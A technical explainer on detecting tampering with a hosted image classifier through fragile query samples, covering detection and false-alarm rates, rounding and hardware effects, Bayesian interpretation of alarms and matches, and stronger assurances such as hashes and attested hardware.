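He and colleagues tested their selected samples against the face-recognition backdoor and the two stop-sign attacks described earlier, and against storing a CIFAR-10 classifier's parameters in 8 bits instead of 32. The table gives the share of trials in which no sample flipped when the verifier saw only the top label. For comparison, the last column gives the miss rate that two independent samples would have, which is the single-sample rate squared.

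| Attack | 1 sample | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Stop signs to any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.50% |
| Stop signs to "speed limit 100" | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.05% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% | 23.94% |

Two selected samples did better than two independent ones against every attack, presumably because the second activates neurons that the first leaves inactive. In the preprint, two selected samples detected the first kind of stop-sign attack in every trial, while two fragile samples picked at random detected it in 92.9% of trials.

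These results support the paper's claim that fewer than ten samples are enough when the host returns only labels. The paper also says that fewer than three are enough when the host returns more. This holds when the host returns the top three labels, where one sample exposed all four attacks, but not always when it returns probabilities. When He and colleagues saw every class's probability to two decimal places, one sample detected compression in 71% of trials, three in 99.25%, and five in 99.99%.

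With two samples, they detected compression in 84.7% of trials from the top label alone, but in only 69.9% when they also saw that label's probability. This is puzzling because the verifier can ignore the extra information, so it can't make detection harder. They note that most of the top probabilities round to 100%, but this would explain the drop only if they compared the probabilities and ignored the labels. A verifier who gets both should count a change in either.

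The very low miss rates are also little evidence of how the samples would perform against other versions of the same attack. Making 500 candidates at 3.2 seconds each takes about 27 minutes, so making new ones for each of 10,000 trials would have taken half a year. The trials must have drawn repeatedly from a stock of finished samples, apparently against one altered model per attack. They show only that most selections from that stock would detect that particular model. The paper is also inconsistent about how many samples are needed. Eight samples missed compression in 0.04% of trials, but a separate analysis puts the number needed for a 0.1% miss rate at 18.

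He and colleagues tried more varied changes on a network that recognises 40 faces. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a randomly chosen share of the weights and detected more than 95% of the changes when that share was 1%. But this noise is 10,000 times as strong as the weakest noise Yin and colleagues used. The network also had only one layer, so it had no hidden neurons that could be inactive.

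Independent tests suggest that such small sets are risky. At the flip rates that Hoque and colleagues measured for this method, a 99% chance of detection requires 13 samples for a backdoor and about 46,000 for gentle fine-tuning of the last layer, which flipped the predictions on only 0.01% of samples. They measured these rates on individual samples that were not selected for coverage, but no selection could make up for a rate as low as 0.01%.

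Developers of other methods report needing similarly few samples. Aramoon and colleagues, in *AID* (2021), detected eight kinds of tampering with at most four samples. Bai and colleagues used five IBSF samples, each tied among ten classes, and detected every kind of tampering they tried on CIFAR-10 in all trials. A single sample detected the attack on one image 65.2% of the time, so the formula predicts that five samples would miss it in about five of the 1,000 trials (100 random draws of samples for each of ten altered models). A perfect score is therefore plausible.

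### One flip or two

He and colleagues say that raising an alarm after any flip guarantees no false alarms, because an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same input. That holds if nothing else about the service changes. In a real service, a sample very close to the boundary may occasionally flip for a harmless reason, such as two machines rounding numbers differently.

Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of a harmless flip. With 19 samples, the chance of at least one is

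1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 1 − 0.826 = 0.174

The verifier would therefore accuse an innocent host in about 17% of checks. An alternative is to raise an alarm only after two flips. The chance of exactly one harmless flip is 19 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁸ = 0.159, so the chance of at least two is

1 − 0.826 − 0.159 = 0.015

Raising an alarm only when at least two of the 19 samples flip cuts false alarms to about 1.5%, but it also misses more tampering. If tampering flips each sample with a probability of 22%, the probability that no sample flips is 0.78¹⁹ = 0.009, and the probability that exactly one flips is 19 × 0.22 × 0.78¹⁸ = 0.048. Detection therefore falls from 99.1% when one flip is enough to raise an alarm to 1 − 0.009 − 0.048 = 94.3% when two are required.

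The verifier can recover the lost sensitivity by sending more samples. For a threshold of m flips, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Setting p to the harmless flip rate gives the false-alarm rate, and setting it to s gives the detection rate. Hoque and colleagues use the same formula to find the smallest n for a given m.

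| Samples sent | Flips needed for an alarm | False alarms at a harmless flip rate of 1% | Detection at s = 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 17.4% | 99.1% |
| 19 | 2 | 1.5% | 94.3% |
| 28 | 2 | 3.2% | 99.2% |
| 35 | 3 | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | Over 99.99% |

Sending more samples without raising the threshold can make a check worse. With 100 samples, the any-flip rule raises a false alarm in nearly two-thirds of checks, whereas a threshold of five flips almost eliminates both false alarms and missed tampering. If sending that many queries is practical, the larger set with the higher threshold is better. If harmless flips never happen, the any-flip rule is best because it detects the most tampering for a given number of queries.

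These calculations again assume that flips are independent, but harmless flips can come in groups. A software update that resizes images slightly differently might flip several samples at once and cause a false alarm even with a threshold of two. Flips are also not independent when two samples are paired on opposite sides of a boundary, because a moving boundary normally flips only one of them. The verifier should therefore count each pair as a single sample when setting n and the threshold.

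False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If harmless flips occur independently in each check, a weekly check with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 35 samples and a threshold of three, the chance is about 24%. The owner should decide how many false alarms to tolerate over the whole contract and use that to set the rate for each check.

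### Setting up the check

The owner can choose the numbers as follows:

1. Measure the harmless flip rate. Run the intact model with the same hardware, software and image format as the real service, and send it at least 300 different samples. If none of them flips, the harmless flip rate is probably below 1%. Sending one sample 300 times would show only whether that sample is stable. The owner should control the machine used for this test, because a dishonest host could return a few wrong labels during calibration to make the owner set the threshold too high.

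2. Remove unstable samples. Discard any that flipped in step 1, then measure the rate again on those that remain, since some may have kept their labels by luck. The discarded samples were probably among the most sensitive, so this step has to come before measuring s.

3. Measure s on altered copies. Make several copies for each kind of tampering that matters, such as light fine-tuning, a backdoor and 8-bit storage, and run the samples through them in the same environment. Record the flip rate for each copy separately, and use the lowest rate among the changes that the check has to detect. If a host might recognise some samples and answer them from a saved copy of the original model, the owner should assume a lower s.

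4. Choose n and the threshold. Start with a threshold of one flip, find the smallest n that gives the required detection rate, and calculate the false-alarm rate. If it is too high, raise the threshold by one and repeat. With a harmless flip rate of 1%, an s of 22%, and targets of 99% detection and under 1% false alarms, this gives 35 samples and a threshold of three.

5. Test the finished set. Run it on new altered copies and count how many raise an alarm. This includes the effect of samples flipping together, which the formula leaves out. Thirty copies without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 10%, so a claim of 99% detection needs about 300.

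6. Fix the samples, n and the threshold in writing before the check. A verifier who sees one flip and then decides to require two has changed the test to suit the result. Sending more samples after an inconclusive result has a similar effect. Under the any-flip rule, a second batch of 19 raises the false-alarm rate from 17% to 32%.

7. Replace samples that anyone outside the owner's team has seen. Leaked samples can stop detecting tampering, but when Bai and colleagues gave an attacker 1,000 IBSF samples, the detection rate of undisclosed ones fell by only about 10%. The host sees every sample in a check, so a verifier who suspects the host should use each one only once. A weekly check with 35 samples needs 1,820 a year, which IBSF could make in about five minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network. After every authorised update to the model, the owner has to make a new set and calibrate it again,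 because the old samples can't distinguish an update from tampering.

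## What a mismatch shows

If the label returned for a fragile sample differs from the recorded one, either the computation has changed or the owner's records are wrong. A change in the computation may come from altered parameters, but it may also come from how the host decodes or resizes the image, or from the hardware or software that runs the model.

| Innocent cause | What usually flips | How to test for it |
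|---|---|---|
| Different hardware or numerical software | Only samples whose top scores are extremely close | Run the intact model on the host's hardware and software |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Fragile samples, and perhaps a few ordinary images | Run the intact model at that precision |
| Different image decoding, resizing or compression | Many fragile samples, sometimes watermark samples too | Put the images through the host's steps before running the intact model |
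| An authorised update | Many fragile samples and some watermark samples | Check the owner's release log |
| A wrong file or label in the records | Anything from one sample to all of them | Rerun the original model on the stored files |

### How rounding changes a label

Computers usually store a network's parameters and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary computer that keeps one significant digit. To work out 7 + 4 − 5, it can start with 7 + 4 = 11, round that to 10, and subtract 5 to get 5. If it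 starts with 4 − 5 = −1 instead, it can add 7 and get 6 without rounding.

A network's scores come from long sums, and different machines add the numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Many processors can add several pairs of numbers with one instruction. They keep several running totals, for example four or eight depending on the processor, and combine them at the end. The order also depends on the number of cores, because each core sums its own share. When Schlögl and co-authors ran one network on nine families of Intel and AMD processors, they got five different outputs for the same image on two-core machines but only three on machines with 16 cores. A host can therefore change a model's outputs just by moving it to a larger machine with the same type of processor.

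Graphics processors (GPUs) add another source of variation because they can use any of several algorithms for convolution, the operation in which a layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. TensorFlow, the software in these tests, timed each algorithm once before the first prediction and then used the fastest, so other activity on the machine could affect the choice. On one GPU, 33 runs with the same network and image produced four different outputs. Across all 75 machines in the study, a single network and image produced up to 26 different outputs.

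These differences are tiny and rarely change the label of a natural image. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled a picture "shirt" with a probability of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor did so with 0.98742346. The researchers then perturbed the picture until "shirt" and "coat" were almost tied. The Intel processors still labelled it "shirt", with a probability of 0.50000011, but the AMD processor labelled it "coat", with 0.49999996.

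### Samples that detect hardware

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, made such images on purpose by perturbing test images until the top two probabilities were within a hundred-millionth of each other or 300 steps had passed. They called these images boundary samples and made 100 for each of three datasets. Running the same network on different processors changed the predicted label for 48% of the samples for MNIST digits, 12% for pictures of clothing, and 3% for CIFAR-10.

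Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme then looked for samples whose predicted labels show which of four processor families ran the classifier. In *iNNformant* (2021), they succeeded with 70.5% of the clothing pictures and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 images they started from. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) builds on this work to identify the hardware and software behind services, including those that run language models.

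An owner makes a fragile sample in much the same way, so if its top two classes are too close to a tie, a new processor will change its prediction as readily as a backdoor. In the boundary samples for which the 2021 study gives figures, the top two probabilities differed by less than two millionths. In the three-class example of a fragile sample, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the gap is 0.01, more than 5,000 times as wide. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is very unlikely to flip that prediction, but modest tampering still can. Once the gap is much smaller than the shifts that tampering causes, narrowing it further adds little sensitivity to tampering. The owner should therefore stop the search while the gap is still well above the rounding differences measured on the host's type of hardware.

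Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, confirmed that rounding can't flip the label of an input that is far enough from the boundary. They used a simple linear classifier and moved an input away from its boundary in tiny steps. When they simulated many orders of addition, none flipped the label beyond 2,400 steps. In 1,000 identical runs on a real GPU, no flips occurred beyond 700 steps, so repeated runs can make a sample look safer than it is. Some flips occurred as rarely as once in a thousand runs.

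Those runs differed because the GPU added partial results in whatever order they finished. Other programs on the same GPU can affect that order. By choosing which program ran in the background, the researchers pushed inputs near the decision boundary to the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. On a shared machine, another customer's work could change the labels of such inputs by accident.

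*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a single GPU usually gives the same result every time, but that two generations of GPU may add the numbers in different orders. The classifier's prediction on a fragile sample can therefore stay the same for months, then change when the host replaces its GPUs.

### Lower precision, altered images and wrong records

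The same paper describes a change a host may make unknowingly. Modern Nvidia GPUs typically run matrix multiplications labelled "32-bit" in a format called TF32, unless someone turns it off. TF32 rounds each input to 10 binary digits after the leading one, while true 32-bit keeps 23, so the rounding is about 8,000 times as coarse. This could flip predictions that ordinary rounding wouldn't. The stored parameters stay the same, so this isn't tampering as defined here, and a hash of the model file would still match.

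*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) compared how software and precision affect neural networks run on small computers. Switching the arithmetic software changed a network's numerical output on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, but didn't change any labels. Converting the network to 8 bits changed 2.7% of the labels. For two larger networks tested on 500 photographs, the conversion changed 8.0% and 6.8%. The CIFAR-10 images whose labels changed were mostly ones the network was unsure about, with an average top probability of 0.42 compared with 0.83 overall. Fragile samples are extreme cases of such images.

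The 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs on every device tested, all of which had ARM processors. Adding integers needs no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the total. An owner who deploys an 8-bit model on such devices, and records the labels from that version, can avoid label flips caused by rounding. This isn't true of all Intel-type processors, because some cap intermediate totals at a maximum value, which makes the result depend on the order.

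Image handling can make much larger differences than rounding. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme associate a PSNR above 45 dB with high-quality lossy compression. At 45 dB, a typical pixel value changes by about 1.4 brightness levels, three times the change that made the TinyImageNet samples fragile. A host that recompresses every upload could easily move those samples across the boundary. *SysNoise* (2023) finds that accuracy on ordinary images can drop substantially when a deployed system decodes or resizes images differently from the training system. Predictions on fragile samples should be even more vulnerable to these differences.

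Mistakes in the records can also look like tampering. Someone may have recorded the labels before saving the images to 8 bits, or numbered the classes from 1 when the host numbers them from 0. The numbering mistake flips every sample, including the watermark samples. An update can also cause many flips if the team that released it didn't tell the team that runs the checks.

### When zero false positives is a fair claim

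He and colleagues advertise "guaranteed zero false positives" for their any-flip check. For that to hold in a real service:

- The host's machines must reproduce the owner's results, or differ too little to move any sample across the boundary.
- The host must decode and resize images exactly as the owner did.
- The stored images and labels must be correct, and nobody may have made an authorised update since the owner recorded them.
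- The verifier must count any deliberate reduction in precision as tampering.

He and his co-authors do meet the last condition, since they list reduced precision among the attacks. But they ran their experiments on one server, with one GPU and one version of TensorFlow, so the absence of false positives there is weak evidence about a model that moves between machines. Their samples may also be less sensitive to rounding than most. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, many of these samples kept their labels even when the model had been tampered with, which suggests that they weren't close to a decision boundary. Methods that aim for a tie between classes put their samples near a boundary, where rounding is more likely to change the label.

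A host can satisfy the first condition with some effort. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, calls for running a model on only one GPU architecture. It also warns that the "deterministic" settings in common software cover only some operations. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point out that Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee exact reproducibility between architectures. Unless the contract specifies these details, the verifier should assume that harmless flips can happen.

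If the records are right, a flipped prediction almost always means that something about the computation has changed, but not necessarily that someone has changed the parameters.

### How likely tampering is after an alarm

The chance that an alarm means tampering also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose 1% of checks are on tampered models, and the verifier sends 19 samples and raises an alarm if any prediction flips. At the rates worked out earlier, with a harmless flip rate of 1% per sample and a 22% flip rate under tampering, the verifier detects 99.1% of tampering but also raises a false alarm in 17.4% of checks on intact models. In 10,000 checks, the 100 on tampered models cause 99 alarms and the 9,900 on intact models cause about 1,723. Only about 5% of these 1,822 alarms come from tampering.

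If the verifier waits for two flips before raising an alarm, the detection rate falls to 94.3% and the false alarm rate to 1.5%. This gives about 94 true alarms and 149 false ones, so about 39% of alarms are true. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of checks run on tampered models.

| Rule | 0.1% tampered | 1% tampered | 10% tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flip among 19 samples | 0.6% | 5% | 39% |
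| At least 2 flips among 19 | 6% | 39% | 87% |
| At least 3 flips among 35 | 17% | 67% | 96% |

For other cases, the verifier can calculate the odds of tampering after an alarm by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 5.7 for the any-flip rule and about 63 for the two-flip rule with 19 samples.

The number of flips is more informative than the alarm alone. If the check uses 19 samples and 1% of models are tampered with, a single flip lowers the probability of tampering from 1% to 0.3%. An intact model produces exactly one flip in 15.9% of checks, while a tampered model does so in only 4.8%, because tampering usually flips several samples at once. Two flips raise the probability to 8%, three to 70%, and four to over 98%.

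These figures again assume that harmless flips are independent. If a single harmless cause flipped ten samples at once, the formula would wrongly make tampering look almost certain. The calculation for a single flip also depends on the assumed 22%, and very light tampering might flip only one sample in 19.

### Samples designed to ignore harmless changes

Some owners want to let a host prune, compress or fine-tune a model but still be able to detect a backdoor. They can't use ordinary fragile samples to distinguish these permitted changes from a backdoor. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, the predictions on most IBSF samples changed after pruning or quantisation as well as after a backdoor was inserted.

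Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, make samples that are meant to keep their labels through routine processing and change them after malicious tampering. As Gao and colleagues describe the method, the owner adjusts a sample X to minimise

L(F(X), T) + α ‖S(X) − S(M)‖

where F(X) is the model's output for the sample, T is the label it should have, and L is the classification error. S(X) lists the sample's scores for each class, and S(M) lists the scores of a natural image M with the label T. The second term makes the model treat the sample more like an ordinary image, which should help it survive small movements of the boundary. The weight α controls how strongly it does so.

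Yuan and her co-authors report detecting malicious tampering with up to 100% accuracy and tolerating fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation with over 75% accuracy. The first figure is a best case and the second a lower limit, so they don't describe a typical check. If the second figure is the share of legitimately processed models that pass, up to a quarter of those models could still raise false alarms.

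A related method by the same team also tries to find which part of the model changed. In *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues hide information about blocks of parameters inside the samples and report an average localisation accuracy of over 99.42%. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, the hidden information comes from hashes of those blocks. Recomputing the hashes would presumably require the deployed parameters, which a customer with only black-box access doesn't have.

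The main objection is that the owner has to decide in advance which changes are harmless. Gao and colleagues note that it's hard to choose settings, such as α, that separate harmless from malicious changes in different situations. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is malicious, because in the same tests by Hoque and colleagues, backdoors changed the labels of fewer ordinary images than pruning or quantisation did. A check that allowed as many changed labels as quantisation causes could therefore miss many backdoors.

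The parameters also don't show whether the owner permitted a change. He et al. count 8-bit storage as an attack, while Yuan et al. count it as normal processing, and either can be right depending on the contract. An attacker who knows that the check tolerates fine-tuning can also try to poison a model slightly enough to pass.

If the owner knows exactly which versions the host may run, it's simpler to authorise those versions and record a separate set of labels for each. A host with permission to use either the 32-bit model or a specified 8-bit version would pass if all the returned labels matched the set for one version, but not if they matched a mixture of the two. This doesn't cover open-ended permission to fine-tune, where semi-fragile samples remain the more natural choice.

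### What to do after an alarm

A verifier should investigate an alarm before accusing the host, ideally in an order agreed beforehand:

1. Repeat the query. Send exactly the same file several times, on different days. If the label keeps switching, the service doesn't compute consistently and the flip is weak evidence. If the new label is stable, something has probably changed for good, but that could be the hardware. A few repeats can miss a rare instability, and a host that saves its answers will return the same label each time. If the old label comes back and stays, the host may have restored the original model, so the verifier should keep dated logs of every answer.

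2. Test the intact model. Run it first where the owner recorded the labels, which will reveal a wrong file or label. Then run it with the host's hardware, software, precision and image processing. If it flips the same samples to the same new labels, the environment can explain the alarm. On a GPU, restart the software between runs, because it may choose different algorithms each time. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking language models, uses a similar approach: it runs the correct model in several configurations that differ only in rounding and uses the results to decide how much variation to tolerate.

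3. Send fresh samples. Choose some with wider gaps between the top two classes, which rounding is less likely to flip. If harmless flips in the two checks are independent, a second alarm under the two-flip rule raises the probability of tampering from 39% to about 98%. If the host has changed its hardware or image processing, the second alarm may have the same innocent cause as the first, so this step can't replace the previous one. The verifier should also fix the number of rounds beforehand.

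4. Ask for the deployment record. It should give the model version, the dates of any updates, the type of processor, the software versions, the numerical precision and the image-processing steps. Logs of what actually ran are better than a list of settings. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once requested a particular software backend, and the program accepted the request without an error but used its default instead. If the host blames new hardware, the verifier can rent the same type and see whether the intact model gives the new labels there. Boundary samples of the kind Schlögl and colleagues made can also test whether the service really runs on the processor that the host names.

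5. Compare file hashes, if the host grants access. The limits of hashes described earlier still apply: a mismatch may come from a harmless edit, and a match counts only if the service loads that copy of the file.

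## What a match shows

When every returned label equals its recorded label, a reader of the result might conclude any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The deployed model gives the recorded labels to the samples that the verifier sent.
2. The deployed model computes the same function as the intact one, so the two would agree on every possible input.
3. The deployed model has the same parameters as the intact one.

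A match shows that the labels agree on the samples. It is also evidence that the two models compute the same function, and this evidence is stronger when the verifier sends more samples and more varied ones. It can't show that the parameters are the same, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. If an auditor reports only that "the model passed", they could mean that the labels, the functions or the parameters match, so the reader should find out which.

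"The same function" can mean the same labels or the same probabilities. The two-weight classifier computes the score 2a − b, with weights (2, −1). Changing the weights to (4, −2) doubles every score. Doubling a score doesn't change whether it is above zero, so every input keeps its label, and a verifier who sees only labels can't detect the change with any number of samples. If the host also returns probabilities, one sample is enough to detect it, because the probability of "A" for the watermark sample x = (1.00, 1.00) rises from 0.731 to 0.881. The change could affect a customer whose system asks a person to review every answer with a probability below 0.8, because the system would stop asking about x. In a neural network, multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by the same positive number has the same effect.

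### Parameter changes that no output reveals

Other changes leave even the probabilities the same. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer. If two neurons swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function with each. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that this works whatever nonlinear function the neurons use.

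A second kind of change, rescaling, works in networks whose neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which many image classifiers do. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Anyone with the parameters can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights w and bias β by c, divide its outgoing weight v by c, and leave its contribution to the next layer unchanged:

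(v/c) · ReLU(c(w·x + β)) = v · ReLU(w·x + β)

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − y + 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3. For the input (1, 1), it outputs 2 and contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the next layer. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, it computes ReLU(20x − 10y + 10), outputs 20, and still contributes 20 × 0.3 = 6. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) writes the same operation for a whole layer as (WD⁻¹)(Da) = Wa, where a is the vector of the layer's outputs, W is the next layer's weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers.

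*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that the neurons in any ReLU network can be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's output, and that some networks allow other such changes. It also shows that, where no other such changes exist, an observer can often reconstruct a network up to the order and scale of its neurons. Even then, the observer couldn't tell which of the equivalent versions the host is running.

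Two networks with different architectures can also compute the same function, which *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) associates with pruning and compression. For example, if a host deleted a neuron that outputs zero for every input, the deployed model would have fewer parameters than the original but give identical answers.

These equivalences hold for exact arithmetic. On a real computer, reordering neurons changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding, as can moving to another processor. Rescaling by 10 also causes rounding, but rescaling by a power of two such as 8 normally doesn't, because it changes only the exponents of the stored numbers. A fragile sample extremely close to a tie might flip after a reordering, but the verifier couldn't tell that flip from one caused by new hardware.

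An unauthorised reordering is still tampering by the definition used here, and it would change the hash of the model file. Customers have no reason to care, since they get the same answers. The owner might care, because the ownership watermark of Uchida and colleagues depends on the position of each parameter, and reordering or rescaling could make it unreadable.

### A large change that the samples miss

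The size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how many labels it affects. Changing the weights of the two-weight classifier from (2, −1) to (3, −1.51) increases the magnitude of both by about half, but the boundary moves only from a = 0.500b to a = 0.503b. About 0.17% of inputs whose two numbers lie between 0 and 1 change label. The watermark sample and the two fragile samples, one on each side of the boundary, all keep their labels. Reducing only the first of the original weights, from 2 to 1.95, is a much smaller change but affects nearly four times as many inputs.

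If a match means that the two models give the same labels, it is therefore almost correct for (3, −1.51). A more worrying change becomes possible if the classifier also has a bias, a constant added to the score. Suppose someone changes the second weight from −1 to 1 and the bias from 0 to −2, so that the score becomes 2a + b − 2.

| Input | 2a − b (intact) | 3a − 1.51b | 2a + b − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
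| Watermark sample (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00, "A" | 1.49, "A" | 1.00, "A" |
| Fragile sample (0.51, 1.00) | 0.02, "A" | 0.02, "A" | 0.02, "A" |
| Fragile sample (0.49, 1.00) | −0.02, "B" | −0.04, "B" | −0.02, "B" |
| Ordinary input (0.20, 0.20) | 0.20, "A" | 0.30, "A" | −1.40, "B" |
| New fragile sample (0.11, 0.20) | 0.02, "A" | 0.03, "A" | −1.58, "B" |

This change gives half of the inputs between 0 and 1 a different label, but all three of the original samples keep their labels and exact scores. The check would therefore miss the change even if the host returned every probability.

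The change adds 2b − 2 to the score, which is zero when b = 1. All three samples have b = 1, so they miss the change. *Not all solutions are created equal* describes the same weakness in neural networks. Changing the first layer's weights along input directions that are absent from a set of data leaves the outputs on that data unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and can vary in as many independent directions, of which 35 samples cover at most 35. If the first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, its weights can change along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,037, without changing the output for any sample.

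This count overstates the problem for most image classifiers. Their first layer usually applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image. A grid covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and 35 images contain thousands of patches of that size, so the samples probably cover all 27 directions. Random tampering is also unlikely to change the weights only in directions that the samples miss. A change aimed at a feature that none of the samples contains, such as a backdoor's trigger, is more likely to go undetected.

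The owner should therefore spread the samples over many parts of the boundary. In the example, one more fragile sample, at (0.11, 0.20), reveals the harmful change. Because this boundary is a straight line, a pair of samples at each of two distant points would nearly determine its position. For inputs with 3,072 values, determining even a flat boundary takes 3,072 well-chosen points. A neural network's boundaries also bend, so no practical set of samples covers them completely.

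Someone judging a match can check which classes were nearly tied on each sample. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the 43 classes in the German traffic-sign data form 903. If all the samples lie near the boundary between "stop" and "yield", a match is weak evidence about how the model separates one speed limit from another. A sample tied among ten classes lies on the boundary between every pair of them, but it tests each of those boundaries at only one point.

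### How strong the evidence is

If a change to the model flips each independent sample with probability s, all n samples match with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, as in the detection formula. After a match, the verifier can use this to work out which flip rates are still plausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of s at which a match would happen only 5% of the time:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 100 samples flips, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true flip rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher than that, the verifier would have seen at least one flip more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 15% for 19 samples without a flip, 8% for 35, and 1% for 300.

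If samples tend to flip together, the bound is looser. 100 samples that amount to only five independent ones give a bound of 45%. The bound also applies only to samples like the ones sent. Even if fewer than 3% of fragile samples flip, more than 3% of a customer's images may get the wrong label. A backdoor, for example, can change the label of nearly every image that carries its trigger.

To find the probability that someone has tampered with the model, the verifier also needs the probability before the check, π. If an intact model always matches, then

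P(tampered | match) = π(1 − s)ⁿ / [π(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − π]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has changed the classifier in a way that flips its predictions on 22% of samples. The predictions on 19 samples would all still match with a probability of 0.78¹⁹ ≈ 0.0089. If they do match, the probability that someone made the change falls to 0.00089 / (0.00089 + 0.9), or about 0.1%. If that probability was 1% beforehand, it falls to about 0.009%.

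A check that allows one flip gives weaker evidence that the model is intact. If the verifier raises an alarm only after two flips, and each sample has a 1% chance of flipping harmlessly on an intact model, a pass lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to about 0.6%.

The figure of 0.1% applies only to a change that flips 22% of samples. The next table gives the probability of tampering after a match for other kinds of change, starting from 10% each time. The rates for the backdoor and the single image are the averages that Hoque and colleagues measured for IBSF samples.

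| Assumed change | Flip rate | After 19 matches | After 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 76% | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |
| Weak noise on TinyImageNet | 22% | 0.1% | Below 0.0001% |
| Changing the answer for one chosen image | 13% | 0.8% | Below 0.0001% |
| A milder change | 5% | 4.0% | 0.07% |
| A very mild or very local change | 1% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| A change that no sample can detect | 0% | 10% | 10% |

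In practice, a verifier has to allow for several kinds of change at once. Suppose the 10% chance of tampering consists of an 8% chance of the change that flips the predictions on 22% of samples and a 2% chance of one that flips none. After 19 matches, the probability of tampering is 2.2%, almost all of it from the undetectable change. A thousand more matches on the same kind of sample would hardly lower it. The verifier would learn more from samples made by another method or near other parts of the decision boundary.

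A match also applies only to the copies of the model that answered, at the time they answered. A large service may run a model on many machines and update them one by one. If one machine in ten runs an altered version that flips 22% of samples, and each query goes to a machine at random, each sample has a 2.2% chance of flipping. A set of 19 samples would miss the altered version about two times in three.

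### What more samples cannot settle

The verifier can't send every possible input, since there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, and has to rely on a selection.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a backdoored model can exist for which no efficient procedure with query access to it and the original can find an input where they differ. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't hide the trigger condition this well. That proof assumes the defender has the model's parameters and labelled examples of the trigger, but a customer with black-box access usually has neither.

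A match is also weak evidence if the host can tell verification queries from ordinary ones, as Hoque and colleagues warn.

### Stronger kinds of assurance

The verifier needs something besides labels to get stronger evidence that the parameters are the same. Gao and colleagues describe checks with access to the parameters as more rigorous than black-box checks. However, they mention a fragile watermark hidden in the parameters that did not detect every change, even though the verifier could read all the parameters.

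A matching file hash shows that the parameters are identical, provided the host gives the verifier access to the file that the service actually loads. The check takes very little computation. The signing standard that Maruseac and colleagues describe also covers configuration files, so it detects changed settings.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs it in a report, and a remote customer can trace the signature to the manufacturer. On the system tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the customer checks one report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU. To cover the classifier, the hashed software must either contain the model or refuse to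 load a model file with the wrong hash. The customer must also confirm that the predictions come from the machine that produced the reports.

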